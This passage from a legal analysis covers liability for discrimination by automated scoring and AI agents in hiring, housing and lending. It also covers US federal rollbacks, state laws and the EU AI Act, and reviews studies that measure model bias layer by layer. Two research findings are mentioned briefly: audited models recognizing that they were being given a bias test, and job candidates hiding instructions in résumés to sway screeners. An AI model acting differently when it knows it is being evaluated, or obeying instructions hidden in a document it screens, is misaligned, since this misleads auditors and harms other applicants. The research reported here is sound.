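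The scorer must therefore bring its scoring within one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and meet the applicable safeguards. The ruling does not excuse the lender. Because *SCHUFA* concerns data protection, an applicant can rely on it without proving discrimination but cannot use it to prove discrimination.

The test resembles Chang's proposal to treat a score as a decision if recruiters almost never depart from it, which is still an academic suggestion in the United States. Such a rule would have helped the tenants suing SafeRent, whose score allegedly worked in a similar way, but probably not Arroyo, because his landlord had chosen the criteria that flagged him.

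The European court has also required fuller explanations than American law does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Under Regulation B, an American borrower can learn which factors counted against her but has no right to learn how they affected the decision.

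## Federal withdrawal and the state and European laws that assign duties

The CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars is part of a wider federal retreat. Since January 2025, agencies have deleted their advice on AI, stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims and begun repealing the regulations that support those claims. Congress has not changed the discrimination statutes, so rejected applicants can still bring most of the claims described so far, though seldom with a federal agency's help. Several states and the European Union have passed laws or issued rules on automated decisions, some of which assign separate duties to developers and deployers.

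### What the agencies withdrew

The EEOC acted first, removing its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, within days of the change of administration. In one of the removed documents, from 2023, the agency had told employers that Title VII could make them responsible for a discriminatory selection tool even if an outside vendor designed or ran it. The document had no legal force, so its removal did not change employers' duties.

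On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. As HUD quotes it, the order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review open ones and consider repealing their regulations on disparate impact. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, and HUD's fair housing office told its staff to concentrate on cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination.

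The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on December 10, 2025. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, such as those of a city housing authority. The repeal took no claims away from private plaintiffs, because they have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Only agencies could enforce the disparate-impact rules. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and HUD proposed to do the same in August.

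On January 14, 2026, HUD published a proposal to delete its disparate-impact test for housing. It allowed 30 days for comment instead of its usual 60, saying the repeal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. The August notice reopened comments for 60 days, but only on the Title VI changes. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the three-step test in its regulation still stands. HUD tried to weaken the test in 2020, but a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023.

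The CFPB published its final change to Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The rule removes the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. HUD's proposal is more modest and, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, does not call disparate-impact claims invalid.

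Two groups of plaintiffs have sued over the CFPB's rule. Two nonprofits and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first case in Washington on May 27. They call the rule arbitrary and contrary to law, and also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The second suit suggests that no court had suspended the rule by then.

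In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing the credit statute, followed the CFPB in ending enforcement of disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### What survives, and who can still sue

An agency can delete its advice, decline to bring cases and repeal its own regulations, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. How much protection an applicant has lost therefore depends on whether the disparate-impact rule came from a statute, a Supreme Court decision or the agency itself.

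| Law | Source of the disparate-impact rule | Can an agency remove it? | Who can still bring the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The statute, since 1991 | No | Applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | The statute's ban on tests that screen out people with disabilities | No | Applicants, after filing a charge |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), for employees | No | Employees, after filing a charge. Courts disagree about job applicants |
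| Fair Housing Act | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | No. HUD can delete only its version of the test | Applicants, directly in court within two years, and some fair housing groups |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation B, until July 2026. The Supreme Court has never ruled | The CFPB has removed it from the regulation | Borrowers, within five years, if a court accepts the theory |
| Title VI | Agency regulations | Yes | No private plaintiff, since 2001 |

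Under Title VII, an applicant has to file a charge before suing, but she does not need the EEOC to agree with her. When the agency closes a charge, it sends a notice that gives her 90 days to sue. Applicants whose disparate-impact charges were closed could therefore still go to court, if they could find a lawyer, but they lost an investigator who could demand an employer's records without a lawsuit. That loss is serious when the evidence is inside a vendor's software, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have found.

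Deleting HUD's test would have a smaller effect, because the Supreme Court has already held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. But before HUD adopted the test in 2013, the appeals courts used several tests, and some balanced a list of factors instead of shifting the burden of proof. Without the regulation, courts in Chicago and New York might apply different tests to similar tenants' claims.

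Borrowers are in the weakest position. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as effectively eliminating disparate impact under the credit statute. That is probably true of federal enforcement but goes too far for private suits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Under *Loper Bright*, courts need not defer to the bureau's new reading or its old one. The statute's text favors the new reading because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable", on which the Supreme Court relied in the housing case. But congressional committee reports from the 1970s show that lawmakers expected courts to apply the reasoning of *Griggs* to credit.

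Striking down the new CFPB rule in court might not help everyone whom a lender refuses in the meantime. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a creditor that acts in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender whose model had a disparate impact in 2026 would surely invoke this protection. The applicant could answer that the new rule does not tell lenders to use any particular model, so the lender had nothing to conform to. No court appears to have decided this question.

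Mortgage borrowers have another route, because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) warns that the risk of a disparate-impact claim "remains very much alive" for many residential lenders. The Act does not cover credit cards, car loans or most small-business loans, so those borrowers have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong.

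The larger threat to all these claims is constitutional. HUD's August notice argues that liability for unintended racial gaps forces businesses to track their customers by race and may lead them to adjust decisions by race to close those gaps, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. The Justice Department makes a similar argument against Title VII. The best answer is that the three-step test prohibits only practices that the defendant cannot justify or could replace with something less harmful. For example, a screening company that starts counting housing vouchers does not treat any applicant differently because of race. The *Inclusive Communities* majority relied on such limits to avoid the constitutional problem, but it had only five votes, and three of those justices have since left the Court.

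States continue to enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending and employment, among other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Steptoe expects the risk for lenders to shift to state enforcement and private suits (*CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

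### State laws that name the parties

Some states have applied their existing discrimination law to automated tools, and others have created new duties for the companies that make or use them. The table lists the main duty under each law. The laws in Texas, Colorado and New Jersey apply beyond employment.

| Law | Main duty, and who owes it | Who enforces it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, employment regulations on automated-decision systems | Employers may not discriminate through these systems. A vendor that is an employer's "agent" counts as an employer | Civil Rights Department and applicants | October 1, 2025 |
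| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | Employers, landlords, lenders and others that the state's Law Against Discrimination covers must justify practices with a disparate impact, including automated ones | Division on Civil Rights and private plaintiffs | December 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits. They must give notice that they use AI | Department of Human Rights and private plaintiffs | January 1, 2026 |
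| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general only | January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | A company cannot answer a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of AI | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, and the courts | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployers must disclose automated tools, explain adverse outcomes, correct data and offer human review. Developers must give deployers documentation | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |

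California's regulations matter most to vendors because they define "agent". The term covers anyone acting on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does the work. The definition is close to Judge Lin's delegation test in *Mobley* and does not mention control. Workday could still argue that the statute itself requires control, a question *Raines* left open, and that a regulation cannot drop that requirement.

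The regulations include an exception similar to Lin's for spreadsheets. Ordinary office software does not count as an automated-decision system unless it makes an employment decision. Under the regulations, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defense. A vendor that withholds its test results as privileged would have difficulty using those tests in its defense.

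The Illinois law applies disparate impact directly to AI, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that a doctrine from the 1970s covers a chatbot. It binds only employers, so a vendor is liable only if another part of the state's Human Rights Act covers it. It is also unclear whether the law protects applicants, because it lists recruitment and hiring among the decisions it governs but forbids subjecting "employees" to discrimination. A court would probably read it to protect applicants, since a ban on discriminatory recruiting would otherwise do very little.

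New Jersey's rules cover housing and credit as well as jobs, so they are the most useful in the table for someone like the voucher applicant. The state also forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, so she could challenge the refusal there without proving anything about race. The rules put no special duty on software developers, but the statute forbids anyone to aid or abet discrimination, which could make the vendor liable, much as in Massachusetts.

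**Texas.** Under the Texas statute, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent, so the law would do little about a model that learned a bias nobody intended. It explicitly binds developers, and it would probably cover Judge Lin's example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. But the graduates could not sue under it, and the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Texas's older employment statute, which does allow disparate-impact claims, remains in force.

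Connecticut's SB 5 does not create a new kind of claim against the deployer, and the defense it removes was already weak elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that under the act, employers must now also disclose whether AI was involved when they give the legally required notice of mass layoffs.

### Colorado's retreat

The 2024 Colorado AI Act was the most ambitious law, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On May 14 of that year, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it.

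Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It still gives the person affected rights to disclosure, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of errors and "meaningful human review" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). These rights apply when a tool "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan.

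If an AI agent refuses a woman an apartment in Denver next spring, she could ask a person to review her file. If she has a housing voucher, the review may help her more than the explanation, because a leasing manager can see that most of the rent is guaranteed even if the score does not reflect it. But the new law does not make the refusal unlawful, so she would still need a housing discrimination statute to show that it was.

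How many recommendation tools the law covers will depend on how "materially influences" is interpreted, and courts face the same difficulty with Workday's match scores. The attorney general's draft rules of October 6 include a presumption on this question. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow the presumption and allow at least twelve months for compliance after the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber notes that this offer does not bind future enforcement.

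A suit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed in April against the old law could delay the new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills reports that enforcement is already suspended because of that suit, but the October draft rules keep the January 1 start date.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruiting and selecting workers, targeting job ads, filtering applications and assessing people's creditworthiness.

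The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include private renting. A tenant-screening score built from credit records may qualify as an assessment of creditworthiness, which is on the list, but a leasing assistant that turns people away for other reasons probably does not. The Act therefore has no clear counterpart to the American case law on AI and housing.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
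| Before use | Manage risks, examine training data for bias, write documentation and instructions, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Assign trained people to oversee the system. Lenders must also assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitor the system and correct faults | Follow the instructions, make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, keep logs for at least six months, and report serious problems |
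| Toward the applicant | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to understand its output | Tell people that it is using the system, and explain its role in a decision if they ask |

Article 25 moves a company from the right-hand column to the left. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- modifies the system substantially
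- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these, changing a system's intended purpose, matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose a small company tells an ordinary AI assistant to rank job applications, although the assistant's provider never offered it for hiring. The company has arguably changed the intended purpose and taken on a provider's duties, including examining training data it has never seen. It could argue that typing an instruction does not change the purpose, but the EU AI Act defines intended purpose by what the original provider specified, which in this example did not include hiring.

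The original provider must still supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers will want to include that restriction in their terms. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

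The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay them until December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems. The delay leaves employers and lenders under data protection law, including the *SCHUFA* ruling, and the EU's older equality directives.

National regulators will enforce the Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. An applicant cannot claim damages under the Act. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. A victim of discrimination must therefore sue under national equality law, perhaps using the provider's documents as evidence.

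### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like any other system, so New Jersey's rules would probably have survived it and Colorado's act would not.

The White House then acted alone. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, lists an executive order of December 11, 2025, a Justice Department task force to sue states, and a proposal to Congress in March 2026. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported another federal proposal that named the same law, two months after Colorado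 repealed it.

An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. GLACIS noted in June that neither Congress nor a court had overridden a state AI law, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI statute in late October. But Goodwin lists the administration's pressure among the concerns that led Colorado's legislature to rewrite its act.

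Executive Order 14281 also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. That will be hard to argue from the existing statutes. The Fair Housing Act and Title VII invalidate state laws that require or permit discrimination, but not those that forbid more of it, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets states give applicants greater protection. A Supreme Court ruling that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional would be a much greater threat to the state rules, because it would probably invalidate them along with the federal ones.

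### Should a statute divide the duties?

The best argument for a statute that names each party's duties is that courts take years to decide whom the law covers. Derek Mobley's suit is nearly four years old, and nobody yet knows whether the law covers Workday. Mikhail Arroyo waited almost ten years after the refusal for an appeals court to decide that CoreLogic was too remote from it. A statute that binds "developers" settles whether they are covered on the day it takes effect. It can also assign each duty to the company able to carry it out, because the vendor knows how the score works and the landlord knows whom it has turned away.

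A law that requires AI systems to be tested or documented can also apply before anyone is harmed. Discrimination law depends on a plaintiff, who often does not know that software rejected her, while a duty to test or document applies whether or not she finds out.

One objection is the cost, which Crenshaw complains Colorado has not estimated. A more basic objection is that a company can fall into several categories or move between them. One company may develop a model, sell a product built on it and use that product on its own applicants. Under Article 25, a business can become a provider without noticing, by writing a few lines of instructions. Small deployers are the least likely to notice and the least able to meet a provider's duties.

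Procedural duties can also weaken the claims they are meant to support. Colorado's 2024 act presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the act's procedures, and gave a defense to companies that followed recognized risk-management frameworks. A landlord sued over a biased score could have used compliance records as evidence of reasonable care. The presumption applied only to suits under that act, but defendants would probably have cited it in others. Where only an attorney general can enforce the duties, as in Texas, an applicant gets no remedy under them unless that office acts.

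So far, laws that extend existing discrimination rules to automated tools have lasted better than laws that create detailed new duties. California's, New Jersey's and Illinois's are all in force, while Colorado replaced its detailed law before it took effect and the EU postponed its own. This may be because detailed duties cost more, or because a new statute is easier to oppose than an amendment to an old one.

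The two approaches can work together if the statutory duty produces evidence that a discrimination plaintiff can use. None of these laws directly gives the voucher applicant the approval figures for each stage. California's rules come closest, although they apply only to employment. They require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, which is long enough for a plaintiff to ask a court for it.

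## How AI agents come to discriminate, and whose choice caused it

Approval figures for each stage would show whether the voucher applicant lost the apartment because of the score or the AI agent, but not whose decision made the agent behave as it did. Several companies build the agent in layers. The developer trains the language model, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The vendor may fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, and it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any applicant's details. The deployer adds criteria and data, connected tools supply results from elsewhere, and a user types a request.

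| Layer | How a disparity can enter | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Training links names, places or colleges to race and to risk | Developer |
| Fine-tuning, system prompt and workflow | An instruction to prefer steady wages counts against voucher holders | Vendor |
| Criteria and data | The application form includes the racial makeup of the neighborhood | Deployer |
| Connected tools | A screening score ignores vouchers | The tool's supplier designed it. The vendor or deployer connected it |
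| Request | A user mentions her race and asks for a "safe" area | User |

Researchers test a layer by changing it and leaving everything else alone.

### The trained weights

The standard test for hiring discrimination, which comes from economics, is to send employers pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates for real US job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Human recruiters in a large field experiment showed a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favored women. The researchers suspect that later training aimed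 at reducing bias caused the reversal, but they did not test that.

A 2023 study is weak evidence against a 2026 product, and a plaintiff may not find better evidence in newer tests that vary people's names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and sex remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The advantage of being listed first among four candidates was about the same size as the largest demographic difference they measured.

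Gaps are easier to find when the prompt states the applicant's traits outright. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applicants for a loan, a job and an apartment. In the apartment test, every applicant had the same income, credit score and references. On a 100-point scale, the models rated Black applicants 1.62 points higher than white ones on average, and white men without degrees 3.56 points below Black women with degrees. Gaps this small change the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off, which the deployer sets. The Fair Housing Act and Title VII protect white men too, so a gap is not lawful just because it disfavors them.

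Developers should also be cautious about a test that finds no bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models candidates who were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time and usually described the task afterward as a bias test. Recognizing the test may not explain the ties, since the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, but a test that a model recognizes may still be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

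### What the vendor and the deployer add

The largest recent gaps come from a mortgage experiment. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian neighborhoods in five states. They copied each application, keeping the applicant's finances the same but moving the home to a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34.0% of their copies. Its average gap across all states and groups was 12.0 percentage points. A small model from Mistral had almost no gap.

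The experiment also separates some of the layers:

- A version of the same Llama model that another party had fine-tuned for finance had a smaller average gap, 8.8 points. But it cited insufficient cash more often for minority neighborhoods, although the prompt said nothing about cash.
- An instruction to ignore neighborhood demographics cut the original Llama model's gap to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.
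- A reminder to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised the gap of a third model, Qwen, from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

A vendor that adds a sentence against bias to an AI agent's instructions changes the agent's behavior, but it cannot know in which direction until it tests the result.

The models could react to the neighborhood's racial makeup because the researchers put that figure in the application. A lender that did the same would be responsible for that choice, however the model used the figure. The lack of credit scores in the public data probably exaggerated the effect, because the models had little else to go on. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, a 2025 study, supports this. It found that the gap in recommended mortgage rates between otherwise identical applicants of different races generally shrank when the prompt gave more financial detail.

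Details that an employer adds to a prompt can also widen a gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with hiring prompts on which the models showed little bias, then added material an employer might supply, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favoring Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. A vendor that tests its product without its customers' text could miss this bias.

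Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by editing the signals for race and sex inside the model. This requires access to the model's weights, which for a commercial model usually only the developer has. The employer whose text triggers the bias can remove that text but cannot make this edit.

### The user's request

Some discrimination depends on what the user says. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York for *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, a National Fair Housing Alliance study. The prompts described the home seeker as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. Some added preferences, such as a budget and a short commute, or a family's wish for safety and community.

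Adding preferences to the request usually increased the number of models that steered people by race. For the family request in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side to Black users, often with fewer opportunities, and mainly North Side zip codes to other users. The budget-and-commute request led to little steering outside Houston. The user in these tests stated her race and a vague preference, but she never asked the model to take her race into account when interpreting that preference.

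An audit of GPT-4 in 2024 had already found racial steering. The newer study gives testers a reason to include vague requests and more than one city, but the models it tested are now old, so it doesn't show that current ones steer.

### Agents that act over several steps

Most of these experiments ask a model for a single answer, while an AI agent may collect documents, use tools and pass a file along. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to how agents work by building hiring committees of them. Three agents screened each candidate and three more made the final decision, debating when they disagreed. The researchers altered details in real résumés and logged more than 311,000 records using small models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

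Candidates with a career gap were hired at nearly the same rate as those without one. But with GPT-5.4-mini, the agents' private assessments contained gap-related warnings for 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without. A single GPT agent requested extra checks on Black and white British candidates about equally often, while the committee of agents requested them for 35.7% of the Black candidates and 30.5% of the white ones. Both used the same model, so the difference came from the vendor's design. Nobody carried out the checks, and the agents wrote the private assessments only because the researchers asked for them.

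Adding steps does not necessarily increase bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found no consistent increase when they told four models to reason first, simulate a panel or ask for more information. But each test was a single call to the model, with no tool running, so the results are only weak evidence about a leasing assistant that consults a real score.

### What a simulation leaves out

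These experiments cannot show why a particular landlord's AI agent refused a particular applicant. Simulated applicants usually differ in only one respect, while real applicants also differ in debts, income and rental history. A test that varied only applicants' names could find no difference in how the leasing assistant treated them, even if the screening score gave no weight to housing vouchers. Researchers also don't have the deployer's cut-off or its instructions to the AI agent, and they rarely know how often employees overrule it. An employee might correct a biased recommendation or follow it without checking.

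The better test uses the product itself, with the deployer's settings and its past applications.

### Dividing an 18-point gap

Suppose an expert could rerun the property manager's 400 applications, 200 from white applicants and 200 from Black applicants, changing one layer each time. The figures are invented, and for simplicity only Black applicants hold vouchers.

| Change, with everything else fixed | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap in points | Points removed |
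|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 (60%) | 84 (42%) | 18 | 0 |
| Use another developer's model | 120 (60%) | 86 (43%) | 17 | 1 |
| Delete the vendor's instruction to prefer steady wages | 120 (60%) | 88 (44%) | 16 | 2 |
| Lower the manager's cut-off | 126 (63%) | 98 (49%) | 14 | 4 |
| Make the score count vouchers | 120 (60%) | 112 (56%) | 4 | 14 |

The score is the main cause. The last row also shows a less harmful alternative that the applicant can propose at step three of the disparate-impact test.

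The one-point change from swapping models amounts to two applicants. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the expert should run each version several times, including the unchanged one, to see how much the result varies when nothing changes. That variation has to be measured in the same way as the effect it is compared with. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two runs, and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. They later proved that six groups produce a ratio of about 2.25 even when no bias exists.

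Each row also depends on the replacement. An expert can delete an instruction but can only replace a model with another, which may have its own biases. A developer could fairly object that the second row compares two products and does not measure how much bias the developer's model contributed.

### When no single layer is responsible

The points removed add up to 21, which is more than the whole gap, so they are not shares of blame. The last two changes overlap because both let in voucher holders who scored just below the old cut-off.

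The order of the changes also affects how much of the gap an expert attributes to each one. Suppose that together, the new model and the deleted instruction make the AI agent approve 75% of the people who pass the score, whatever their race. If the expert makes those two changes first, the gap falls from 18 points to 15, and correcting the score removes the remaining 15. If the expert corrects the score first, it removes 14 points, and the changes to the AI agent remove the last 4. One point depends on both, because two applicants reach the AI agent only under the corrected score and are approved only by the corrected AI agent. An expert could average the two orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, and assign 14.5 points to the score and 3.5 to the AI agent. This is a convention, and a court need not adopt it.

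The test doesn't work when two layers reject the same people. Suppose 36 voucher holders account for the whole 18-point gap. The score rejects all of them, and the vendor's instruction separately tells the AI agent to refuse them because they have no payslips. Correcting only one layer leaves the gap unchanged because the other still rejects them, while correcting both closes it. The screening company and the vendor could each truthfully say that the result would have been the same without its layer.

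The opposite can also happen. If the AI agent refuses only people who have both a low score and no payslips, correcting either layer closes the whole gap, so each company appears responsible for all of it. In the first situation, an expert who changes only one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither company caused the gap, so the test should also include changing layers in pairs.

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested 18 models by having them choose interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful. When the models were given only a job description, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. When the researchers added a memo saying that the employer's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing medical conditions, the unlawful share was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. The employer's memo prompted the violations,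 but the size of its effect depended on the choice of model.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), from a research lab at Visa, describes simulations of credit scoring in which groups of AI agents showed bias that the researchers could not trace to any individual agent. They recommend testing such systems as a whole. That is sensible advice for finding bias, but it gives a court little help in deciding which company caused it.

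### Who holds the logs

To rerun the 400 applications, the expert needs records from several companies.

| Record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Applications, final decisions, employees' overrides | Property manager |
| System prompt, conversations, calls to tools, the version in use on each date | Leasing-assistant vendor |
| The score's inputs and weights | Screening company |
| The exact version of the model | Developer |

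Probably none of them recorded the applicants' race, so the expert would have to estimate it from names and addresses, as Meta does for housing ads. If the developer has retired that version of the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the decisions exactly.

A complete set of records may be impossible to get. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that no single company can see enough of a hiring system to audit all of it. They point to New York City's law on hiring software, which requires employers to obtain annual bias audits but lets vendors refuse to take part by claiming trade secrets. They cite research finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

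*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a seven-stage process at Barcelona's public employment agency. The agency cannot see how its platform matches and ranks candidates. Its analysts also leave no record of how they choose search keywords or make the final selection, so nobody can later check those two human stages either.

Logs are still useful without a rerun. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an audit that sorts applicants into ten bands by the risk score the AI agent received, then compares refusal rates between groups within each band. A gap within a band suggests that the AI agent caused it. But this audit would miss the main problem in the voucher case because it relies on the score being correct.

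The AI agent's written reasons are much weaker evidence. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral explanations for decisions that differed by race or sex, so a log of acceptable reasons does not clear the vendor.

The log should also record who gave each instruction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests whether résumé screeners can tell apart instructions from a hiring manager, who may waive a job requirement, a recruiter, who may not, and a candidate who has hidden them in a résumé. If the log doesn't separate these sources, the employer and the vendor could each blame the other for a discriminatory instruction.

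The vendor, which may be a defendant, usually decides what the log contains and how long to keep it. An applicant's lawyer should therefore write to all the companies early and demand that they preserve the system prompt, the model version and the decision. Otherwise, an ordinary software update could erase the evidence before anyone sues.

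## Applying the rulings to general-purpose AI agents

Even with complete logs of what each company did, a court would still have to decide who is liable. No American court appears to have ruled on a discrimination claim over a general-purpose AI agent, so lawyers have to reason from rulings about narrower products such as CrimSAFE and Workday's screening tools.

Four versions of the voucher case show how far those rulings extend. The criteria come from the landlord, a vendor, the model itself, or an individual who wants to sort people or neighborhoods by race. Any party might be liable for its own conduct, for what others did, as someone's legal agent, or because a statute names its role. An answer is "settled" here if a statute, regulation or appeals court ruling supplies it directly, "arguable" if existing authority offers some support to both sides, and "untested" if no court has considered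 a similar question.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Legal agency requires both parties to consent, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not consent. The *Restatement* therefore calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that this sentence begins with the words "at present" and that the *Restatement* cites only one article in support, which leaves room for a different rule. Some scholars favor a different rule. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already allows for agents who use their own discretion and depart from their instructions. Anthony Bellia, by contrast, argues that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognizable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White take a middle position, arguing that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software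 becomes more autonomous. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the literature, observes that the debate is mostly about common-law countries.

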